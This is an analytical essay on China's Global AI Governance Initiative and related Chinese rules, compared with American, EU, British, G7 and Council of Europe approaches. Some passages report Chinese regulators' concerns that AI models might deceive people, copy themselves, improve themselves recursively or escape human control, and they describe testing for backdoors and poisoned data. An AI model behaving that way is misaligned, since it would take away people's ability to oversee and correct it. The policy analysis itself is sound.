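Beijing's case for the Initiative starts from the premise that AI affects every country, including those that have never trained a large model. Beijing therefore calls AI governance "a common task faced by all countries" and argues that all of them should have a say in it. In December 2024 Fu Cong, Zhang Jun's successor at the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI was "not a pie to be divided among a small group of people" (Minlu Zhang, 2024, *UN envoy urges equitable AI tech access to bridge North-South divide*). He added that a small number of countries should not decide its governance either.

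Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies argues in his essay on the Initiative that the bodies through which Western governments cooperate on AI are all highly exclusive. His examples include the AI Partnership for Defense, the AUKUS pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. In his view, rich countries' control of the rules keeps developing countries out, and their technical weakness makes it even harder for them to take part. He also thinks that governing AI through rival "small circles" artificially magnifies its risks.

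The same few countries also hold most of the technology. Yao Xu (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes how computing power, data, models and standard-setting are becoming concentrated in a few states and leading companies. Yao's team warns that developing countries may remain "data providers, market consumers, and rule adopters". Quan Yan, a media scholar in Guangdong, says in an interview in the same collection as Lu's essay that the profits of AI go to its owners while society as a whole bears the harm. If so, those harmed have a fair claim to influence over the owners.

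Beijing accepts that AI is dangerous but objects to governments using the danger as a reason to keep the technology for themselves. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, asked countries to keep AI under human control and, in the same passage, to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". This objection rests on the view that poverty is itself a security threat. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, quote Xi's maxim that "failure to develop is the greatest source of insecurity". If that is right, a control that protects one country by slowing another's development makes the other country less secure.

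Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences makes a more philosophical argument in another of the essays. She distinguishes objective risks from subjective ones, and notes that the same danger alarms a country with weak defences more than one with strong defences. She concludes that countries should build their ability to manage risk instead of fearing it. Lang doesn't apply this argument to export controls, but it suggests spreading expertise widely.

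Beijing's case has considerable merit, and some of its support comes from people who distrust Beijing. Huang warned that democracies should not be naive about Chinese motives, but thought they had an obligation to give developing countries a voice. He argued that AI governance will suffer if those countries can take part only in forums that China dominates. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 General Assembly resolution on helping other countries build AI capacity.

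Beijing's argument is weak where it moves from claiming a say in the rules to claiming a right to the technology. People who live near a chemical plant have an interest in how it operates, but that does not entitle them to the chemicals. Chinese officials could answer that AI is more like electricity, which Xi mentioned in his 2026 speech along with the steam engine and the internet, and that nobody should have to do without it. That reply is strong for a poor country that wants AI for its clinics but much weaker for a major military power that wants the most advanced chips, and Washington's stated reason for the controls was mainly military.

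The Initiative combines these two grievances, although they have different causes. Yao's team says that poor infrastructure, high costs, weak support for local languages and a lack of governance expertise hold developing countries back. It says elsewhere that export controls can also limit smaller countries' choices and make cooperation more expensive. Still, if Washington abolished the controls, China would gain far more than the countries it claims to speak for.

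### Exports and influence

Critics have long suspected that China's generosity is a way to win sales. *Behind China's Plans to Build AI for the World* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, was one of the first articles to argue this. It said that while Western governments wrote the rules of the road, Beijing was "building the road itself". Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that Huawei announced a $400 million investment in cloud data centres in Saudi Arabia two months before the Bletchley summit.

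DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026) explains how such sales can turn into dependence. A government that has bought Chinese data centres, for example, has a reason to buy the next layer of technology from China too, because the parts will work together. Each purchase makes switching more expensive. Chinese policy banks and business associations help arrange the deals. Free software can also create dependence. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from July 2026, that the popularity of Chinese open-source models gave Beijing a rare chance to make the world dependent on its technology.

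*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) agrees that China is pursuing its own interests, but points out that the United States did much the same with the internet, whose rules reflected democratic values and also benefited Western companies. Basu adds that Chinese products are often cheaper and easier to deploy than Western ones, which is a good reason to buy them. Yao's team insists that aid should build local skills and avoid creating "new forms of technological dependency". That is a worthy aim, but the team does not explain what would stop Chinese vendors from preferring dependent customers.

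The best reply is that the countries buying the technology make their own choices. Qiao-Franco and van Beek argue that countries with a colonial past guard their independence closely, and that many combine Chinese hardware with American software. John Lee of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reports that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations welcomed the Initiative and also adopted a joint statement on safe AI with the United States. Ros (2025), writing from Cambodia in *China's Global AI Governance Initiative in a Multipolar World*, says competition among several powers brings developing countries both opportunities and challenges. Basu finds that these countries use Chinese AI selectively and have not accepted all of Beijing's vision.

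Qiao-Franco and van Beek also question the picture of a confident China extending its power, and think fear matters as much as ambition. Since 2022 China has faced controls on chips and then on investment, and it has turned to developing countries partly to avoid isolation. The charge of self-interest is therefore more accurate but no more damaging, since a proposal can serve the country that makes it and still be worth accepting. A sensible buyer would ask how hard it would be to stop relying on China. After a quarrel with Beijing, a ministry can keep running an open model it has downloaded, but it may lose access to a Chinese cloud service it rents.

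### Sovereignty and censorship

The clause on sovereignty draws the harshest criticism. Lee complains that the Initiative makes the state the final judge of digital standards and ethics. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* states its objection in its title. Under this clause, an American company offering a chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese rules on political content, and if foreign governments complained, China could accuse them of interfering in its internal affairs.

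Basu warns that a Chinese language model might censor material on, for example, the right to protest, wherever in the world people use it. A Chinese company that did this in a country that protects free speech could still be obeying every local law, so the sovereignty clause would not help users there.

China's defenders can reply that any foreign company has to obey local law, and that the European Union expects this of American firms. The clause also applies to Chinese exporters, and the Chinese version would make them answerable in foreign courts. Many former colonies see sovereignty as protection against a richer country running their affairs, so they are unlikely to hear the word as code for censorship. Lu offers a philosophical defence, tracing the Initiative's "people-centered" principle to the ancient Chinese idea that the state exists to serve the people. He says the principle also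 absorbs Western thinking about human rights.

These replies hold only for relations between states. Respect for sovereignty protects a government from other governments, but it does not help a citizen whose own government censors AI. The clauses on privacy and discrimination could help such a citizen, but only if the government chose to write them into law. Basu thinks many developing countries are willing to consider a larger role for the state but also see value in human rights safeguards.

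China's conduct raises doubts about how it would apply its principles. In 2021 it signed a UNESCO text calling for an end to mass surveillance, which Huang says would have banned China's own practices. His editors at the newsletter ChinaTalk found the call for open source "particularly awkward" because the CAC had recently blocked Hugging Face, a popular American site for sharing AI models. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan cited Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data to reduce its reliance on Chinese technology. She found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort despite its calls for respect for other cultures, though Beijing would presumably answer that Taiwan is not a country.

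### Promises that are hard to check

A government would struggle to prove that another had broken the Initiative. States should "gradually establish and improve" their laws, take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI and respond to ethical concerns "in a timely manner". The Initiative sets no deadlines, requires no reports and gives nobody the job of checking compliance. No clause requires the Chinese government to let foreigners see anything. The opposition to coercive trade measures, which is aimed at Washington, is one of the easier clauses to test.

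The proposed UN institution does not fill this gap. Qiao-Franco and van Beek infer from the lack of detail about its functions that China is not ready for new oversight bodies or binding treaties. Based on remarks by Chinese ambassadors, they think China wants the United Nations to host discussions while each country stays free to write its own rules.

Lu treats the looseness as a strength. He calls the Initiative a "non-binding open framework" that sets minimum standards and lets each country adapt the rest to its circumstances, which he thinks could break the deadlock over global rules. The Bletchley Declaration gives his view some support, since vague wording made that text easier to sign as well. But a loose text can only be a beginning. Quan, a fellow contributor, argues that countries need tools for verifying how AI systems work before they can trust one another, and that AI governance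 will not get very far without such tools.

### The Shanghai Declaration and the Action Plan

China expanded on the Initiative in two longer documents, both released at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The *Shanghai Declaration* came out in July 2024. The version published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), replaces the Initiative's "we would like to suggest" with "we agree", although it lists no signatories.

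The new document covers ordinary life more fully. It promises to monitor and soften the effect of AI on jobs, to use AI in health care and care of the elderly, and to involve the public in decisions through consultations and surveys. It supports the free flow of data "in accordance with the law" and opposes "discriminatory and exclusive data training". It also proposes that countries share their methods for testing and certifying AI systems. It names the United Nations as the "main channel" for governance but drops the idea of a new UN institution.

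Premier Li Qiang presented the second document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, on 26 July 2025, together with a proposal for the body that became WAICO. The full text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) replaces the original eleven points with thirteen, most of which are about building and using AI. New passages cover clean power, data centres and computing standards, the energy and water that AI consumes, and government departments as early users. In *From innovation to deployment*, Jun Wu (2025) interprets the plan as a shift from treating AI as a laboratory invention to treating it as infrastructure for countries to install throughout the economy.

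The Global AI Governance Action Plan devotes one of its thirteen points to safety, and goes somewhat further there than the Initiative did. It proposes that countries share information about AI threats and develop emergency responses. Elsewhere it suggests platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, which would allow one country to accept another's test results. It also names the established international standards organisations, a new UN scientific panel on AI and a UN dialogue on AI governance as places where some of this work could happen.

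The plan is also more cautious about open source. In 2023 China asked for AI technologies to be available to the public. By 2025 it wanted safety guidelines for open-source communities and the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology. The plan does not define "sensitive", so a government could use the word to justify withholding almost anything, much as Chinese officials accuse Washington of doing with "national security".

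Both later texts are politer than the Initiative. They replace its attacks on exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures with mild appeals to avoid or remove technical barriers, and they omit its military clause. But on the day he presented the plan, Li still said that a handful of states and firms might turn AI into an "exclusive game", and he spoke of a shortage of chips, according to Cyprus Mail's *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025). Chinese officials seem to have moved the criticism from the texts into speeches, probably so that more governments could support the documents.

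Neither text contains a target that an outsider could measure. Xi set a few in his July 2026 speech, promising developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years and an AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries. He gave no comparable figure for safety, such as how many models a laboratory must test or how quickly it must report an accident.

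## China's positions on AI ethics, security and transparency

The Initiative devotes only a sentence or two each to ethics, risk testing and traceable AI. China's domestic rules are much more specific and are the best guide to what Beijing means by these terms. Some of them bind companies, while others, usually with "norms" or "framework" in the title, are advice from official committees.

| Text | Date | Status in December 2026 |
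|---|---|---|
| Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | Published 25 September 2021 | Guidance |
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | In force since 1 March 2022 | Binding |
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | In force since 15 August 2023 | Binding |
| Ethics review measures for all science and technology | In force since 1 December 2023 | Binding, on trial |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024; new versions in September 2025 and 2026 | Guidance |
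| Measures for labelling AI-generated content | In force since 1 September 2025 | Binding |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments | In force since 1 January 2026 | Binding |
| Ethics review measures for AI | In force since 20 March 2026 | Binding, on trial |
| Interim measures for human-like AI services | In force since July 2026 | Binding |

### Ethics

The English version of the Initiative from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes the principle "We should put ethics first." The Chinese phrase, *lunli xianxing*, is closer to "ethics goes ahead", meaning that people should think about the harm a technology may do before they build it. The Communist Party and the government had already made *lunli xianxing* a requirement for science and technology in general in March 2022.

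In September 2021 an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published six basic ethical norms for AI, on human wellbeing, fairness, privacy, human control, responsibility and ethical education. It added 18 more specific norms for the people who manage, develop, supply and use AI. The norm on human control, the most concrete of the six, gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI at any time and to shut the system down. But the committee attached no penalties, and people could not have sued under the norm if, for example, their bank offered only a chatbot.

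The foreign ministry presented these ideas internationally in its November 2022 position paper on AI ethics. The paper, which contains only recommendations, asked governments to put ethics first, to make developers restrain themselves, and to avoid immature technology that might have serious consequences. The Global AI Governance Initiative reused much of this a year later, including the passages on accountability and on limiting the power of those who control AI.

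Ethics review gives the principle some force. China introduced general rules for it in 2023, which AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* reproduces in English, and ten government departments added special rules for AI in 2026. According to the Chinese text, the AI rules were issued and took effect on 20 March. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes a full translation, dates them to 3 April, when they were announced. The AI rules cover AI research and development in China that may threaten human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

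Suppose a company wants to build a system that adjusts diabetic patients' insulin doses without waiting for a doctor. The project leader must apply to the company's ethics committee, or to an outside review centre if the company has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithm, data source, planned tests and intended patients, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the meeting. They consider, among other things, whether the training data are biased, whether users can override the system and whether its logs record enough to establish responsibility.

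The committee has 30 days to approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again. (The Chinese term for this last option means that a second review follows, though Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification".) If the committee refuses, the applicant has three working days to appeal.

The insulin system needs review by a panel of outside experts as well as the committee's approval. The rules list the projects that need this second review, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that may endanger people's health. The provincial authorities organise the panel, or a ministry does if the company is a central state enterprise, and the panel has another 30 days to respond. The committee then makes its final decision based on the panel's opinion. It normally checks the project again at least every six months, whereas twelve months is usually enough for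 projects not on the list.

The procedure is serious, though a company's own committee carries out most of it. The departments require the company to let the committee operate independently, but its members may hesitate to stop a project that their employer has spent heavily on. The outside panel corrects for this only in listed cases. The rules set no fines of their own and refer instead to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress.

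The list also includes algorithms and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or guide "social consciousness". *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the committees' job in its introduction as ensuring that technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the "Communist Party-led social order". The final rules refer only to "public order". CSET's reading is still reasonable, because a system that only guides opinion goes to the same kind of expert panel as one that could kill a patient.

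Many chatbots may avoid the panel. Article 26 says that the expert review may be unnecessary if the authorities already check ethics when they register or approve an AI service. That spares companies from doing the same work twice, but it also means that the officials who police online content may make the ethical judgement. The text does not say that companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, although Geopolitechs comments that they must.

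It is too early to judge how well China's AI ethics review system works. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 in the provinces that host national AI pilot zones. It mentions algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as the problems that prompted the programme.

China then offered other countries a much looser version, the International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, which it released on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a call for countries to manage ethics throughout the life of an AI system and to sort risks by type and severity, "in light of their national conditions". The ministry promised to promote the open-source release of tools that explain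 AI decisions, protect privacy or reduce bias. Xinhua reported no equivalent of the 30-day limit or the expert panel, and a government could support the plan without setting up an ethics committee.

### Security

The Initiative's principle is equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, a word that means both security and safety. Chinese regulators have issued binding rules on security, above all to control political content, but have relied mainly on guidance to address safety, meaning accidents and loss of control.

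The Interim Measures for generative AI are the most important of the binding rules. The CAC and six other departments issued them in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public.

Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their models from producing material that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines social stability. They must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and protect personal data. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop the output, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The CAC's stricter April 2023 draft would have required all generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed.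 After criticism from companies and scholars, the regulators asked only for effective steps to improve accuracy.

A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise society also needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. Almost any popular chatbot meets that description. The clearest guide to what the assessment involves is a technical document that TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published in February 2024. It lists 31 risks, including eight about socialist values and harmful content and nine about discrimination.

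In outline, a company preparing to launch a chatbot must compile at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to 90%. It then asks 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A third test uses harmless questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture to check that the model does not refuse too much. The model may decline no more than 5% of these, so the company cannot simply block every question about politics. The company submits the results through the provincial branch of the CAC and waits for approval before launch. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

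In the same document, TC260 told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for those dangers.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, also by TC260, discusses them at greater length. In the first version, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), the committee warned that a future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, calls version 2.0 of September 2025 a "significant upgrade". In that version, the committee added preventing loss of control to its governing principles and proposed grading risks by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale of deployment. These criteria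 partly define the Initiative's risk levels.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that it has made cyberattacks more automated and easier to launch on a large scale. It also says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps produce the next, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction escape human foresight and control. The committee had treated loss of control as a future danger in 2024, but now saw one of its possible causes as already visible. It also added a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that can plan and act for a user.

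However, the framework imposes no legal duties, and TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" in the same sentence in which it claims to give equal weight to development and *anquan*. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre who was involved in the work, also said that China still needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

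The amended Cybersecurity Law does little to change this. The amendments, which the standing committee of China's legislature adopted in October 2025, brought AI into the law for the first time. The new AI provision commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives companies no specific instructions. Other amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity breaches to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which matters to AI companies mainly because they also run networks. The new provision reads much like the title of *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026), a translated article from the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, which presents cybersecurity law as a way to protect AI's development.

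China's latest binding rules, interim measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interaction, took effect in mid-July 2026, according to a weekly bulletin from a Chinese research centre for industrial cybersecurity. They give regulators a way to deal with emotional dependence, which the ethics pilot programme is also meant to address.

### Transparency

The word "transparency" does not appear in the English text of the Initiative, which instead asks for trustworthy AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". The Chinese version uses four adjectives, meaning reviewable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. It does not contain *touming*, the usual word for "transparent", so the translators did not drop the term. The Initiative comes closest to transparency when it asks developers to make AI easier to explain.

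Traceability means that someone with access to the records can later work out what a system did and who was responsible. Disclosure means that people outside the company and the government receive information. A company could make its system traceable by keeping complete logs for a regulator without disclosing anything to the public.

Chinese regulators distinguish traceability from transparency. In the 2026 ethics rules, traceability means keeping logs that cover every stage of a system's development and use, while transparency means "reasonably" disclosing its purpose, basic logic and potential risks. The rules do not specify who should receive that information. The Interim Measures also call for providers to make their services more transparent, and the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for both transparency and traceability. Beijing's policies thus include transparency, but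 its rules on what companies must tell the state are much more detailed than its rules on what they must tell the public.

The CAC has run an algorithm registry since 2022. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, explain that companies must register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise society. A short-video app, for instance, has ten working days after launch to give the CAC details of its algorithm and a report assessing the algorithm's risks. The CAC publishes only a registration number and a brief description. The Interim Measures go further for generative AI, requiring providers to explain the source, size and type of their training data and how their algorithms work if inspectors ask. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

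Xie, Ren and Zhou note that the app must explain the basic logic of its recommendations to users and offer a button to turn personalisation off. Users can therefore learn that the app favours videos like those they have already watched, but they cannot find out whether the company concluded in its own assessment that the app was making teenagers ill.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content combine disclosure and traceability, according to a client note by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A company that makes a video generator must put a visible label on each clip and a hidden one in the file's metadata, with the company's name or code and a reference number for the clip. When a user posts the clip on a social platform, the platform must check the metadata and tell viewers that AI made it. If the metadata are missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the clip as suspected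 AI content.

A user can ask the company for a clip without the visible label, perhaps for a film or an advertisement. The company may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the clip, but it must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The clip must still carry the hidden label. If the user breaks the agreement, viewers may be deceived, but the authorities can still trace the person who requested the clip.

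There are good reasons to give regulators more information than the public gets. A published account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals exploit them, and few members of the public could use a training log. Regulators can also demand records that no company would publish voluntarily. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write Framework 3.0, described to CNR a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. If all of these worked, they would probably reveal more than a voluntary safety report would.

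But such a system depends on the regulator. If officials overlook a danger or choose not to mention it, outsiders lack the records to correct them, and a foreign government cannot tell whether a Chinese model passed a test for dangerous capabilities or was never tested. This is a serious weakness for the risks in the Bletchley Declaration, because an accident with a frontier model could affect other countries.

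Chinese companies may fill part of the gap. In July 2025, several Chinese institutes released voluntary safety commitments for AI companies, adding frontier risks and international cooperation to an earlier version. IT Home (2025) reported that a state research academy said it would work with the signatories to put the commitments into practice through disclosure and testing. The academy's wording leaves unclear how much would be disclosed to the public.

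### Political content and frontier risks

Chinese officials and scholars rarely disagree publicly about which of these dangers is the most serious. Their differences show in which dangers they warn about and which warnings become law.

Several of China's best-known experts put catastrophic risks first. In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), joined Yoshua Bengio and others in London for the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety. They warned that groups with little technical skill might be able to use some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants called for joint action against such attacks and the misuse of biology. At Fudan University, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) wrote a report on risk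 and ethics in an age of superintelligence.

CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that most Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate is about whether it threatens humanity. Chinese policymakers also still care about ideology. A few days after TC260 released Framework 3.0, the translator David Cowhig posted an article on a Chinese collection of training data, describing its purpose partly as keeping the data "ideologically pure". He lists the article in *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (2026).

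The China AI Safety and Development Association shows how these priorities coexist. Yao and other experts launched it in February 2025 as a network of universities and state research centres. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conclude that the association's leading experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophe. They think the government backs the association mainly because it wants a voice in international discussions, and that the government's immediate priority is economic growth. Some member institutes test whether models produce material that harms China's image, and some test whether models would help a user make dangerous chemicals. When Singer and colleagues wrote, the association had no apparent role in testing models and did not impose binding safety requirements on Chinese developers.

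The binding rules support their view of the government's priorities. A company has to file even a weak chatbot because it might influence public opinion, but it does not have to file a far more capable model that it uses only in its own laboratories, even though a model that could escape human control might do so there. The ethics rules may cover some of that research, but their list of projects that need expert review does not mention self-improvement, cyberattacks or biological weapons.

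A defender of the Chinese approach could argue that political control has at least produced a working system of filings, tests and inspections, and that regulators can add frontier risks to it more easily than they could build a new one. This is a good argument, but it would be stronger if regulators had added a pass mark for such risks in the three years since the Interim Measures took effect. They would also have many developers to supervise. The newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China.

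In November 2026, Chinese officials said they were preparing safety standards to cover AI from development to deployment, as well as legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to the news site AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Unlike the Interim Measures, standards for development could apply to a model before any member of the public used it. The officials gave no timetable.

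## How the Initiative differed from American, European and British approaches

Western governments had no common approach to AI when Xi announced the Initiative in October 2023. Biden was about to make American developers report on their most powerful models. The European Union was negotiating a general law on AI, Britain had decided against a new law for the time being, and the G7 was finishing a voluntary code for companies. Diplomats were also drafting a treaty at the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. The EU law and the treaty reached their final form only in 2024, so their wording also reflects what governments learned after Bletchley.

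### The American order and the G7 code

Biden's executive order gave the US government information about frontier models but no power to stop a company from building or releasing one. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register, required a company to report to the government if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind could help someone design a pathogen.

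Owners of very large computing clusters, those with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, also had to report them. A cluster that sustained that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. The Commerce Department could change any of these provisional figures.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, its protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of its red-team tests. Until the government wrote guidance on testing, the company also had to hand over any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require the company to publish any of this.

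In the same order, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. This mattered to Chinese companies because they could still rent computing power on chips they could not buy. He also asked for a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download, which he thought offered "substantial benefits to innovation" but also "substantial security risks".

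Biden argued that the United States had to reduce AI's risks to enjoy its benefits, and that the speed of progress compelled it to lead "for the sake of our security, economy, and society". Much of his executive order covered civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy, but its reporting duties concerned weapons, hacking and loss of control. In The Wire China, Triolo contrasted this concern about malicious actors obtaining advanced models with Chinese regulators' attention to what models take in and produce.

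The G7 asked companies for more openness than Biden did, but could not compel them. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists eleven actions. It asks developers to test models before release, partly with outside help, and watch for misuse afterwards. They should also share information about incidents, protect model weights and, where possible, mark AI-generated content. For every significant new model, the code asks them to publish a report that includes its limitations and the results of red-teaming. An American company that followed the code would therefore have published much of what Biden's order required it to report to the government.

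The code covers dangers ranging from chemical weapons and self-replicating models to bias and threats to democracy. The G7 leaders said in their joint statement, carried by GovInfo, that they wanted to protect individuals, society and "shared principles including the rule of law and democratic values". They meant the code to guide companies while governments worked on more lasting rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the wider framework around the code as the first policy package on human-centred AI that the G7's democratic leaders agreed on.

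### The European Union, Britain and the Council of Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by its use. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Triolo wrote that legislators later had to scramble to add generative AI. The act divides AI systems into four tiers of risk:

- **Unacceptable:** practices that the EU bans, such as most police use of live facial recognition in public places.
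- **High:** systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, which companies may sell if they meet strict conditions.
- **Limited:** systems such as chatbots, whose providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI.
- **Minimal:** everything else, with almost no new duties.

Under the EU's AI Act, software for ranking job applicants is high-risk, so a company that sells it must assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the results. If the company breaks these rules, a national authority can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a banned practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. The same software would have been far below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in Biden's executive order, even though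 it could discriminate against women.

The European Commission's *Regulatory framework proposal on Artificial Intelligence* justifies the act by the need for trust. The Commission holds that most AI systems pose little or no risk, but that the law must address the dangers some create before Europeans can trust the technology. The European Parliament's *EU AI Act*, a guide for the public, also presents regulation as a way to improve conditions for developing and using AI. Supporters of the act thus saw it as good for both businesses and citizens, though many businesses disputed this.

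Britain took nearly the opposite view of legislation. The government's March 2023 white paper set out five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. A bank that used AI to decide on loans would answer to the financial regulator for how it treated customers and to the data protection regulator for how it used their information. In his speech on 26 October, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

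For frontier models, the British government relied on its new AI Safety Institute and the testing agreement from the summit's second day. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the summit's purpose was to identify the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. There is a sound argument for learning what the models can do before writing laws about them, but a developer could refuse a test without breaking any law.

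The Council of Europe's (2024) treaty is the only one of these texts that creates duties between states. It requires governments to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can choose between the treaty's own rules and "other appropriate measures".

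The convention's negotiators wanted a "globally applicable legal framework" that preserved "shared values". They opposed the use of AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. However, governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* calls the intent laudable but criticises such exemptions as the usual result of having to satisfy many countries.

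### Point by point

| Point | The Initiative | Western approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rights | The "rights and interests" of people in general, and equal rights for countries | Individuals: civil rights in the American order, human or fundamental rights in the European texts and the G7 code |
| Sovereignty | Suppliers must obey local law and stay out of other countries' affairs | A lesser theme; the G7 code and the convention let governments apply them in their own ways |
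| Which risks come first | Disinformation and political interference, followed by misuse by terrorists and criminals | US order: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control. EU: health, safety, fundamental rights. Britain: frontier models. Convention: threats to rights and democracy |
| Access to technology | Equal right to develop AI, with no barriers in the supply chain | US order: reports on foreign cloud customers. G7 code: protection of model weights and trade secrets |
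| Open source | In favour | US order: consultation on benefits and risks. G7 code: safeguards against unauthorised release |
| Who sets the rules | All countries, by consensus, with a possible UN institution | US: the president, working with allies. EU: its own legislators. Britain: existing regulators. G7 and Council of Europe: members and chosen partners |
| Legal force | None | US order and AI Act: binding on companies. G7 code: voluntary. Britain: existing law, with voluntary model tests. Convention: binding on states that ratify it |

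The Initiative differs most from the Western texts in how it treats rights and access to technology. The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, mentions human rights three times but not sovereignty or supply chains. The English version of the Initiative from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses "sovereignty" twice and "supply chain" once, but never "human rights". The word "rights" occurs four times, twice referring to the rights of countries and twice to those of "humanity" and "various groups".

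Counting words can mislead, though. The Initiative lists democracy and freedom among "humanity's common values", while the Declaration does not mention democracy. Few people would conclude from this that China cared more about democracy than the other parties at Bletchley. China was also one of the 29 parties that agreed to the Declaration, which does mention "human rights". The Initiative's omission of that phrase therefore shows what Chinese officials emphasise when they write alone, not that they refuse to sign a text containing it.

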